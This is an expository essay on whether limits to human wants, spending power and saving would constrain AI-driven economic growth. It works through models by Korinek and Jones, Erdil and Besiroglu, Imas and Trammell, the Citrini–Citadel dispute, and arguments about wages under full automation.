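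Britons' spending on light has fallen since 1900, and Americans no longer buy enough extra cloth to keep textile workers employed, but total spending hasn't fallen in the same way. Autor observes that American household consumption largely kept pace with income over the same century in which farming, textiles and steel shed most of their workers. People moved their money to other things, many of them new. This is good evidence that limits on demand for individual goods haven't yet limited total spending. But those households took a hundred years to become several times richer, which gave inventors a long time to come up with new things for them to buy.

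## What forecasts of AI-driven growth assume about demand

Some forecasters think AI could raise output far more in a few decades than it rose over the past century. They model in detail how machines could produce more, but mostly take for granted that people would want the extra output.

### When a cheaper task takes a smaller share

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three scenarios for the American economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues treat the economy as a large collection of tasks, some of which AI speeds up or takes over, and attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

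| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Net return to capital (6.5% without AI) | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The main assumption about demand is a single number, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. If a task's relative price falls by 1 percent, buyers use only about 0.5 percent more of it relative to other tasks, so its share of total spending shrinks. Economists call goods or tasks with this property gross complements.

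Suppose a law firm spends half its budget on research and half on court appearances, and AI makes the research cheaper while the cost of court appearances stays the same. The table shows the results with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Price of research | Share of budget spent on research | Cases the budget pays for |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 100 |
| 25 cents | 33% | 178 |
| 1 cent | 9% | 331 |
| Free | 0% | 400 |

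The firm uses far more research than before, but it couldn't handle more than 400 cases even if research were free, because each case still needs time in court.

Korinek and colleagues take the figure of 0.5 from earlier work on automation, which drew it from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. This evidence is about how employers combine different kinds of work, so it doesn't show how much people would want in total.

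### Enough of one thing, but never of everything

The same mathematics can describe consumers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* to answer the objection that people will always want some things from other people. They call growth explosive when world output in a year is at least 30 percent above its previous peak.

Imagine that people consume only bread and haircuts. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on each, we can write their utility as

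2 × bread × haircuts / (bread + haircuts).

In this example, one unit each of bread and haircuts gives a utility of 1. A thousand units of bread and one haircut give just under 2, and no amount of extra bread would raise it to 2. A thousand units of each give 1,000. People can have nearly all the bread they can use, and bread then takes a tiny share of their budget, but they can't run out of uses for bread and haircuts together, because doubling both always doubles utility. The model allows relative satiation, in which plentiful goods take a shrinking share of spending, but rules out satiation in everything.

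Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much GDP would rise if machines could supply unlimited amounts of everything except a fixed fraction of goods that only people can provide.

| Share of goods only people can provide | GDP multiple, elasticity of 0.33 | GDP multiple, elasticity of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 128 |
| 10% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 89 | 36,000 |

They consider a share of 5 to 10 percent and an elasticity of 0.7 realistic, so they expect this preference to leave room for GDP to rise a thousandfold or more. The calculation shows that a few scarce goods needn't prevent a huge rise in output, but it isn't evidence that people would want that much, because the formula assumes they would.

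Epoch AI, a research group, has a model that anyone can run online. In *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment so as to give a typical household the most utility over time. The household consumes a single good, and its utility from *c* units is

(*c*^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*),

where *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Setting *η* to 1 gives the logarithm. If *η* is above 1, utility has a ceiling, but the household always prefers more. Tasks are gross complements in production, as in the Anthropic scenarios. Epoch calls this a "relatively simple specification of demand" and acknowledges that it leaves out differences in tastes and changes in what people buy as they grow richer.

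In GATE, the household also cannot choose between consumption and free time. In the Anthropic scenarios, the labor force grows by 0.33 percent a year with or without AI. Neither model therefore lets people shorten their working week as they grow richer, which they have done since the nineteenth century. This omission matters less as automation advances, because people could then work less without reducing output much.

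Korinek and colleagues don't model saving either. They assume that the stock of machines and other capital rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the price of renting it. They also leave out the possibility that job losses would reduce spending and so cause more job losses. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's public guide to the scenarios, lists disruptions to total demand among the omissions. It adds that several reviewers wanted a clearer statement that the model also omits the extra demand from building data centers. Leaving out these effects on demand could therefore make the forecasts too high or too low.

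### Tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2015) examined whether computing could make economic growth accelerate without limit, which he called an economic singularity. He concluded that the answer depends mainly on how well information can substitute for other inputs.

The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year. Growth speeds up even though innovation doesn't, because the cheaper input takes a growing share of spending. At the same elasticity, cutting the price of research to 25 cents would raise its share of the law firm's budget to 59 percent, while at an elasticity of 0.5 the share would fall to 33 percent.

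Nordhaus then compared six predictions with real data, and Hanson reports that four failed. For example, productivity growth should have been rising, but it was slowing. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes his conclusion as no singularity before 2100. His data predate today's AI systems, so they are weak evidence about what those systems will do. Another prediction was that capital's share of income would approach 100 percent. The American labor share has since fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent, which is still far from zero. Tests like these can show whether computers are displacing other inputs, but not whether people would want the extra output.

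### How much people would save

Very fast growth requires a lot of investment, so somebody has to put off consumption. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, firms can build AI workers as they build other machines. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year if each AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the computing cost of matching a human brain at about $15,000, so people would need to save about 20 percent, which is similar to past saving rates in Western countries. If they saved only 5 percent, an AI worker would have to cost less than about $2,100. Erdil and Besiroglu fix the saving rate instead of deriving it from what people want, though they note that people might save less if they expected to be much richer later.

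Trammell and Jones use a rule to infer the value of money from interest rates, and we can use the same rule to work out what people would choose. If machines return 30 percent a year and people discount the future at 1 percent a year, they are content with how much they save only if the marginal utility of a dollar falls by 29 percent a year.

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility falls by 1 percent when consumption rises by 1 percent, so people would choose consumption growth of 29 percent a year. With *η* at 3, marginal utility falls three times as fast, so they would choose growth of about 10 percent. Under the exponential bounded formula, 1 − e^(−*c*), with *c* in units of $20,000, each extra $5,800 of yearly consumption lowers marginal utility by the required 29 percent. People would therefore raise their yearly consumption by $5,800 each year, however rich they were.

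The table starts each person at $40,000 a year and compounds returns continuously.

| Years later | Logarithm | *η* of 3 | Exponential bounded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $727,000 | $105,000 | $98,000 |
| 25 | $56 million | $448,000 | $185,000 |
| 50 | $79 billion | $5.0 million | $330,000 |
| Growth rate in year 50 | 29% | 9.7% | 1.8% |

If these people lived entirely on returns from capital, the one with logarithmic utility would reinvest about 97 percent of their income, and the one with *η* at 3 would reinvest about 32 percent. The person with the exponential formula would reinvest about $19,300 a year at any income, which would become a negligible share as their income grew.

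A ceiling on utility therefore doesn't by itself stop growth. Utility has a ceiling when *η* is 3, yet consumption keeps growing at almost 10 percent a year. Growth fades under the exponential formula because extra consumption loses its value more and more abruptly as people get richer. Growth can continue if invention raises the ceiling.

The evidence on *η* is mixed. If we take the historical decline in working hours at face value, *η* is at least 1.2, which would limit consumption growth to about 25 percent a year. The Anthropic scenarios point to a higher value. In them, without AI, capital returns 6.5 percent a year and output per worker grows by 1.67 percent. If people discount future well-being by 1 percent a year, that combination is consistent with an *η* of about 3.3. The true value may be lower, since part of the 6.5 percent probably compensates investors for risk. We can't infer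 from either estimate how people with fifty times today's income would behave.

Higher returns could make up for a high *η*. With *η* at 3, people would choose consumption growth of 30 percent a year if machines returned 91 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's example requires even more productive machines, because for output to grow 30 percent a year when people save only 20 percent of it, each dollar of machines has to produce $1.50 of output a year. But under the exponential formula, no fixed return could keep consumption growing at 30 percent. Doubling the return would roughly double the amount people added to their consumption each year, but that amount would still be a shrinking percentage of the total.

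### Growth without more consumption

Output could keep growing after most people had all they wanted to consume, because GDP also includes new machines and factories, even those used only to build more factories.

A few owners who kept reinvesting would be enough to produce fast growth. Suppose they start with 1 percent of all capital, earn 30 percent a year and reinvest everything, while everyone else spends all their returns. The total stock of capital would grow by just 0.3 percent in the first year. After 18 years, the reinvestors would own more than half of it, and the total would be growing by 16 percent a year. After 25 years, they would own 88 percent, and the total would be growing by 26 percent a year. Averages can therefore be misleading, because people who soon have enough would have less and less effect on the growth rate.

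Some owners might behave this way because they want power. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that military strength, chip production and energy use could grow explosively even if GDP didn't, and contest goods such as weapons could absorb much output. Other owners might pay for research into new goods, or give their money to people who would spend it. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that AI systems might one day own property and buy things, in which case human wants would no longer be the only source of demand.

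In the extreme Anthropic scenario, what owners of capital want already matters a great deal by 2030. Total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Nearly all the extra output therefore goes to people as owners of capital rather than as workers, and they must find a use for it or pass it on to others.

### Food and string quartets

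Slow GDP growth wouldn't necessarily mean that people had run out of wants. In an example from Trammell and Jones, food output grows 5 percent a year, but once someone invents the string quartet, the number of performances grows by only 1 percent a year. Food and music can each give people only a limited benefit.

As food becomes plentiful, each extra meal is worth less to people, so the price of food falls relative to the price of a concert. As people spend a growing share of their money on music, music counts for more in real GDP growth, which falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent.

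We can illustrate this with numbers by using *c*/(1 + *c*) as the utility from each good, a simple case of the formula that Trammell and Jones use. At the start of the table, people have ten units of food and one of music.

| Years later | Food's share of spending | GDP growth | Real GDP with quartets | Real GDP with food only | Utility with quartets | Utility with food only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
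| 0 | 25% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 2.1 | 11.5 | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.5 | 131.5 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

After a century, real GDP has grown 38 times as much in the economy without music, even though both economies have the same amount of food and people with music are much better off. Trammell adds that if the music then disappeared, real GDP would fall further. Two economies could therefore have the same food and nothing else, but very different real GDP, because one of them once had music.

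This is a problem for forecasts in which consumers have homothetic preferences, meaning that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way. Erdil and Besiroglu prove that GDP rises in exact proportion to utility in their model of consumers, but the proof depends on this assumption. The assumption fails for food and string quartets, on which rich and poor people would spend different shares of their budgets.

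Trammell also describes an economy in which every good becomes free and unlimited, one after another, but GDP growth never accelerates. By the time each good becomes free, people have shifted their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Someone who looked only at GDP would miss an enormous improvement in what people had.

### Whether AI would become a small part of the economy

Diane Coyle argues that economists who study AI concentrate on supply and rarely ask "what the higher productivity will be for," and she criticizes the Anthropic scenarios as an example. She thinks growth comes from solving problems that people still have and care about, so a technology stops driving growth once it has solved its problem. She imagines a monk in 1450 who copies manuscripts by hand and sees one of the first printing presses. Europe then produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within fifty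 years presses were printing millions of books. The monk might have expected printing to become the main source of economic growth, but it became a tiny part of the economy, and Coyle expects the same to happen with AI.

She is right that the scenarios don't explain what people would want the extra output for. But they already include the shrinking share she describes. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of the tasks it performs by 55 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, this lowers spending on those tasks by about a third relative to spending on other tasks, before wages and the cost of capital adjust. GDP still ends up 32 percent higher than without AI.

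The best reply to Coyle is that machines able to do all human work, unlike printing presses, could also produce whatever people wanted next. When presses made books cheap, spending moved to things presses couldn't provide, such as haircuts and houses. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about labor. Firms can use their earnings to build more presses but not more workers, which has always limited growth. General-purpose AI and robots would remove that limit.

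Trammell gives the simplest version of this argument. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output grows at the saving rate times the number of robots each robot can build in a year. That number could be very large, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But the argument also depends on homothetic preferences, as Trammell acknowledges. If spending kept moving to new goods whose output grew slowly, GDP might grow slowly too. Trammell argues that it would be absurd to conclude that AI had changed little, because machines would be making vastly more of everything people make today, along with many new things.

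Coyle may therefore be right about AI's share of the economy, but a small share wouldn't mean a small effect on people's lives. Her comparison with printing works best if AI remains limited to mental work, as the Anthropic scenarios assume through 2030. It could also hold after full automation if people came to spend most of their money on things machines can't make more of, such as beaches or historical artifacts. Trammell estimates about a one-in-three chance that a permanent bottleneck of this general kind will arise before growth reaches ten times today's rate, and about a one-in-two chance that growth will never exceed that rate for any reason.

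### Four years or a generation

Assumptions about wants matter little for a forecast that ends in 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra 32 percent is about what the American economy would gain in 14 years of ordinary 2 percent growth. Millions of Americans already live on incomes far more than 32 percent above the average, and they haven't stopped spending. If this forecast fails, it will probably be because AI is less capable than expected, firms adopt it slowly, or customers lack money.

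Forecasts of explosive growth over a generation depend much more on how much people want. If output grows 30 percent a year, it rises about 14-fold in ten years, 190-fold in twenty and more than 900-fold in 26. World output per person would pass $500,000 a year after about 14 years and reach nearly $13 million after 26. Trammell notes that a thousandfold gain is, in a sense, larger than the difference between bare subsistence and middle-class life today.

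China's experience shows that demand can keep up with very fast growth for decades. Its economy grew by around 10 percent a year during its long boom, a rate that multiplies output about elevenfold in 25 years. But Chinese families were buying refrigerators, cars and phones that people in richer countries already owned. Demand worldwide could grow in a similar way for a while, as people buy what richer people already have. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase GDP by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

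However, some of what the rich have can't be provided to everyone, such as the best sea views and other people's time. The rich also save much of their income, so their spending may be a poor guide to what a whole society would buy with the same income. Once everyone had what the rich now buy, consumption could keep growing by 30 percent a year only if people wanted far more of the same things or inventors kept creating new things they wanted to buy.

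## Whether an automated economy could run short of buyers

Forecasts of rapid growth mostly assume that somebody will buy what machines produce. Martin Ford disputed this in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He argued that an economy built on mass markets must eventually decline if machines take most jobs, because the people who depend on those jobs are "the same individuals who buy the products produced." Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that the economy could shrink because most people couldn't afford what technology could make. Imas cites both in his essay on negative growth and models the problem they describe.

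An automated economy could run short of buyers even if people still want more, because laid-off workers may be unable to pay for what they want. But someone else now has the money that used to be their wages, and total spending falls only if that person neither spends nor invests it. A lasting shortage of buyers therefore requires that some people can't afford what they want while those with money have little use for it.

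Imas pictures an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing and the owners buy 200 units a day, although the machines could produce 10,000. The workers are still hungry, and the story assumes that they can't feed themselves with the old nets and ladders.

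### How output could fall by half

In Imas's model, firms produce only what people will buy, so

output = baseline consumption / (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the average marginal propensity to consume, weighted by how much of the nation's income each group receives. Baseline consumption is what people buy regardless of their current income. It rises when prices fall, but only up to a limit, because people want only so many toasters. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. AI then cuts prices by 30 percent and nearly eliminates wages.

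| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 5% |
| Average marginal propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Before AI, the first 38 units of spending become income for the people who supply the goods. They spend 62 percent of it, or 23.6 units, which becomes income for others, who spend 14.6, and so on until the total reaches 100. After AI, the first round is slightly larger, at 40 units, but most of the money goes to owners, so the second round is only 9.4 and the third 2.2.

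If lower prices raised baseline consumption to at least 80, about 2.1 times its original level, output wouldn't fall however small the labor share became. Even with no wages, owners would still spend 20 cents of each extra dollar, so output would equal baseline consumption divided by 0.8, which is 100 when baseline consumption is 80. The table shows how far the labor share can drop in less favorable cases.

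| Baseline consumption after AI | Output falls if the labor share drops below |
|---|---|
| 38 | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | Never falls |

Imas writes that the economy would shrink only if the labor share collapsed, but that is true only if people respond strongly to lower prices. With his own figure of 40, output starts to fall once the labor share is below 57 percent. The real economy has been more resilient than that, since American output is many times higher than in 1947 even though the labor share is at its lowest since records began that year. Over long periods, growth in other spending has more than made up for the shift away from wages.

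The formula also does not specify how people without wages would pay for their baseline consumption. If they had no savings, credit or public support, output would fall further.

### Where the savings go

This version of the model also leaves out investment. When owners save, they buy shares and bonds or put money in banks, which lend it out. If people want to save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates normally fall until more projects are worth funding. A warehouse that earns 3 percent a year would lose money if its owner borrowed at 5 percent to build it, but not at 2 percent. Money that workers would have spent in shops then goes to builders, so total spending needn't fall.

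Imas's second version adds investment and a floor on interest rates. Savers who can hold cash at zero interest have little reason to lend at minus 3 percent, so rates may not be able to fall far enough for investment to replace the lost consumption. Before AI, output is 100, of which investment is 15 and consumption that depends on income is 62, leaving baseline consumption of 23. If baseline consumption stays at 23 when the labor share drops to 5 percent, consumers would buy only 46.5 of every 100 units the economy could produce. Firms would have to invest the other 53.5, a larger share than China invested at the height of its boom. If they invest only 15 percent of output, output falls to 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37.

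The floor matters only if good investments are scarce. In the Anthropic scenarios, AI raises the return on capital, which would tend to push interest rates up. But those scenarios are built on the assumption that firms can sell what the new machines make, and even a very productive factory can lose money if it has no customers.

Imas thinks output probably won't fall. He expects automation to be gradual, with people keeping jobs that require physical presence, trust or human judgment. He also expects inventors to create new things for wealthy owners to buy, such as life extension, which would give investors something to fund. And he thinks political pressure would lead governments to act before the economy shrank. Only the reason about new goods depends on whether wants have a limit, since a government could replace lost wages whatever the owners wanted. He still expects weak demand to keep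 growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

### Why firms might cut jobs anyway

Firms may have no reason to stop replacing workers even if they see that doing so could leave the economy short of buyers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each firm gets all the savings from replacing a worker but bears only part of the resulting loss of sales.

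Suppose ten firms each employ people at $100,000 a year, and AI can do a worker's job for $70,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fifth of their pay elsewhere. Each layoff saves the firm $30,000 but lowers the worker's income by $80,000, which reduces the industry's sales by $40,000. The ten firms share that loss equally, so the firm that lays off the worker loses only $4,000 in sales and comes out $26,000 ahead. But if every firm lays off one worker, each loses $40,000 in sales and ends up $10,000 worse off. An agreement to stop the layoffs wouldn't hold without enforcement, because any firm could gain by breaking it.

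This result depends on AI being only moderately cheaper than people. If AI cost $10,000, each layoff would save $90,000, and the firms would gain despite the lost sales, although the workers would not. Also, few workers spend close to half their income on their own industry's products. In the basic version of the model, firms keep selling the same amount at lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count lower wages and profits as losses but don't count what buyers gain from lower prices, so they probably overstate the harm.

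### "Robots Are Us"

Output could also fall because people save too little, as Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two colleagues argue in the paper "Robots Are Us". In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff explains that people in the model work when young, live on their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. Some workers write code, while others provide services that machines can't, which the paper calls "prayers."

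When an advance makes code last longer, coders' wages rise at first, young people save more, and their savings pay for more machines. But old code piles up, and firms need fewer coders to write new code. Kotlikoff compares this to chess, where nobody has needed a better program to beat humans since Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Coders move into the other occupation and push down wages there too. Young people then save less, and the economy can end up with so few machines that it produces less than before, despite having better code.

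Imas reports a simulation with a low saving rate in which a technological advance first raises national income by 7.8 percent, but income then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent and wages fall by 25 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same advance leaves people permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) also find in *Robots* that better robots are more likely to hurt young workers and later generations when saving is low. In some cases, small advances do harm while large ones help.

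Kotlikoff describes this as demand limiting supply, but the problem is almost the reverse of the one in Imas's model. There, the owners of wealth spend too little, so goods go unsold, whereas in "Robots Are Us" they spend everything, so nobody replaces the machines. The result also depends on who saves. In "Robots Are Us", savings come out of young people's wages, so the economy saves less when wages fall. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), by contrast, workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do, so when workers receive more of the national income, the economy saves less and long-run output is somewhat lower.

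"Robots Are Us" fits poorly with evidence that many rich people save a lot and leave money to heirs. Kotlikoff replies that older generations pass on public debts and environmental damage, which suggests they care little about their successors. But each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond.

### The dispute between Citrini and Citadel

On February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. It presents "a scenario, not a prediction" in which AI agents replace large numbers of office workers. Those workers spend less, so companies lose sales, cut more staff and buy more AI, in a loop with "no natural brake." In the scenario, unemployment is 10.2 percent by mid-2028 and the labor share has fallen from 56 to 46 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall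 Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay might have contributed to that week's fall in share prices.

In Citrini's scenario, many of the people who lose income are big spenders. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up making $45,000 as an Uber driver. Such people can live on savings for a few months, so their spending drops sharply only after a delay. Some also struggle to pay their mortgages, which hurts lenders too.

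The trading firm Citadel Securities replied two days later, arguing in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) makes the same objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP," output that never circulates through the economy. He writes that every dollar of output is someone's income. Owners, he argues, spend some of their income and save the rest, and their savings finance investment.

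This is a good answer to the idea of ghost output, but it doesn't rule out a slump. The same accounting holds when output and spending fall together, as they do in Imas's model and later in Citrini's own scenario.

Albrecht also argues that falling prices would naturally limit a fall in demand. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The $15 million it saves becomes either profit or lower prices, so someone has more to spend. Lower prices help people who still have an income but do little for people who have none.

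Whether total spending falls then depends on what the recipients do with the money. If workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents, as in Imas's example, moving 10 percent of national income from workers to owners reduces consumer spending by 7 percent of output. For the United States in early 2026, that was about $2.3 trillion a year. Albrecht points to big technology companies' spending on data centers, which in Citrini's scenario is between $600 billion and $800 billion a year. That is not much more than the $650 billion that Citadel gives for AI investment in 2026. To keep total spending from falling, owners would have to find many other investments or consume far more than Imas assumes.

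Imas's 20 cents is only an illustration. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes that each dollar AI adds to asset values raises consumption by only about 1.6 cents. The two figures may be closer than they look, because a lasting profit of $1 a year can add about $20 to the value of a company's shares.

Citadel lists five conditions for a lasting collapse in demand: much faster adoption of AI, replacement of nearly all labor, no government response, very little new investment, and no limit on computing power. It adds that if companies tried to automate everything at once, computing could cost more than workers. The need for all five conditions makes a permanent collapse unlikely, but ordinary recessions show that demand can fall short for years without machines replacing nearly everyone. Citadel also found little sign of disruption in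 the job market in early 2026, with advertisements for software engineers up 11 percent in a year, but this doesn't show what more capable systems would do.

Citadel ends by arguing that Keynes underestimated "the elasticity of human wants." That may be true, but the worry here is whether people will have the money to buy what they want. The product manager driving for Uber still wants a kitchen renovation but can't afford one.

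### An economy without human buyers

cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that consumers aren't needed at all. Lions would happily eat any spare food, the post points out, but feeding them earns nothing in return. Companies run by AI could trade with one another instead. One might sell electricity to a chipmaker, which sells chips to a robot factory, which sells robots to the power company. Each would use its income to expand, so growth itself would be the final product.

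Trade between companies doesn't by itself add to GDP. The electricity a chipmaker uses, for example, is already part of the value of its chips. But the power company's new robots count toward GDP as investment, so output could keep growing without consumers as long as the companies ended each year with more machines.

They would also have to pay for that expansion. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when automation no longer needs workers' savings. Suppose the next year of automation requires $100 billion of investment, and owners of machines and AI save 40 percent of their income. If they earn $200 billion, they can provide $80 billion, and the other $20 billion has to come from elsewhere. Once they earn $250 billion, they can pay for all of it. Edhan and Hellman call this "automation breakaway." An economy that stayed past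 this point would escape the shortage of savings in "Robots Are Us", because falling wages could no longer stop investment.

Breakaway explains how owners could pay for more machines, but not why they would want them. The owners on Imas's island, who want only fish and coconuts, would have no reason to build more machines. Owners who wanted power, or feared their rivals, would keep building, and a few of them would be enough to sustain growth. So cousin_it is right that growth doesn't require ordinary consumers. cousin_it also calls such a world "our most likely future," but offers little support beyond competitive pressure.

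Growth of this kind might not benefit people. cousin_it compares humans to the native creatures in the video game Factorio, which live among expanding factories. If the creatures offered the factory owner twigs in exchange for water, the owner would refuse, because other companies would pay more for what the owner could make with the water.

### Transfers and shared ownership

A government can replace lost wages by taxing owners and giving the money to everyone else. In Imas's first example, keeping output at 100 would require moving about 52 percent of national income from owners to workers. If cheaper goods raised baseline consumption from 40 to 60, the share would fall to 24 percent. Transfers can sustain output only if the recipients want to buy more. If they, like the owners, already had everything they wanted, nobody would be worse off because goods went unsold.

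Governments would need a new source of revenue, because they now depend heavily on taxing wages. In Citrini's scenario, American federal revenue is 12 percent below forecast just as more people need help. Politicians there propose payments to displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on AI computing. Another proposal would give the public a claim on the returns from AI and pay households dividends.

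Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each job that a firm automates. They find that neither a basic income nor a tax on profits would change any firm's reason to replace workers, though a basic income would support spending. Giving workers a share of profits would help only partly. In the example with ten firms, a tax of $36,000 per job would make each firm bear the full cost of the lost sales, and none would automate. If AI cost only $10,000, the firms would pay the tax and automate. The tax would then raise money for transfers but save no jobs.

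It also matters whether people receive cash or goods. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which machine-made goods become cheap but things like land stay scarce. If people then spend less on machine-made goods, they bid up the price of land with the savings, which benefits landowners. Song finds that people generally do at least as well with cash as with goods that cost the government the same amount, because they can choose what to buy. But if the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum of some good, providing it directly is cheapest.

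Imas prefers to spread ownership of capital through a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's Permanent Fund. People could spend the dividends, which would help if demand were too weak, or save them, which would help if the economy had too few machines. He would bar people from selling their stakes, because someone who sold to pay a debt could end up with neither wages nor dividends.

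He argues that such a fund would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies. That depends on how the fund gets its assets. Alaska built its fund from oil revenue, but a fund that owned much of the AI industry would need taxes, borrowed money or shares that companies were required to hand over, and investors who expected to give up shares might invest less. The fund would also have to acquire most of its assets before wages collapsed, or its dividends would be too small to replace the lost wages.

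## Whether people would still pay for human work

Even if people always want more, they may not need other people to provide it. Under full automation, a machine could give the piano lessons that a family buys with the money it saves on groceries. Endless wants would then guarantee firms customers, but workers' jobs would depend on customers specifically wanting a human to do the work.

In Forethought's essay on labor as a luxury, Trammell calls a good human-intrinsic if people value it partly because a person provides it. For example, part of a concert's appeal is that humans are playing, even if robots could make the same sounds.

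### Jobs, wages and the labor share

The number of jobs, wages and the labor share can move in different directions. Imas gives two examples from research by David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose but fewer people qualified. In warehouses, inventory systems took over the harder tasks, so more people could do the job and employment grew, but wages fell.

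Wages can also hold steady while the labor share collapses. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any kind of work, given enough computing power. Employers never pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If the computing needed to do a nurse's job costs $60 an hour, no hospital will pay a nurse $70. In the basic version of the model, this limit eventually stops wages from growing, while output keeps rising with the supply of computing. If national income grew sixtyfold while total wages stayed the same, a labor share of 60 percent would fall to 1 percent.

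Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, they could produce more than they were paid by working among themselves without AI, and in a competitive economy someone would hire them to do so. This result concerns total wages, so some workers could still lose. *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), adds that he compares full automation with no automation, so workers might still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

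### What comparative advantage protects

Optimists often argue that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when producers specialize in the work that requires them to give up the least of other things. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or give 10 massages in an hour, while a person can write one report or give one massage. The robot gives up ten reports for each massage it gives, while the person gives up only one. Both sides gain if the robot writes reports, the person gives massages, and they trade each massage for between one and ten reports.

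But if a report sells for 10 cents, the person can't charge more than $1 for an hour's massage. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) therefore argues that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a similar point about horses. People still keep them for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

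Barnett's forecast differs from Restrepo's mainly because Barnett assumes that production needs things like land and energy, which investors can't simply make more of. People who wanted to live and farm without AI would have to outbid data centers for land. As machine workers multiplied, each worker, human or machine, would also have less land and energy, so an extra worker would add less output.

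Barnett thinks better technology could outweigh this for many years, but not forever. Even 1 percent productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. People could still live well on dividends or public support.

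Restrepo acknowledges that scarce land would weaken his result, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though that wouldn't help a worker who owned no land.

Both forecasts assume that machines can replace people in every kind of work. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues reply that computing can't replace athletes, because fans care about human struggle and achievement. If they are right, the cost of computing doesn't limit athletes' pay, which could keep rising as fans get richer.

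### How having enough could help workers

If people had enough of what machines make, they might spend their money on one another instead. Trammell illustrates this with the utility function

10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human services only 1. The table keeps human services fixed at one unit per person, since the number of workers per person can't grow much.

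| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Price of one machine-made good, in units of human services | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99% |

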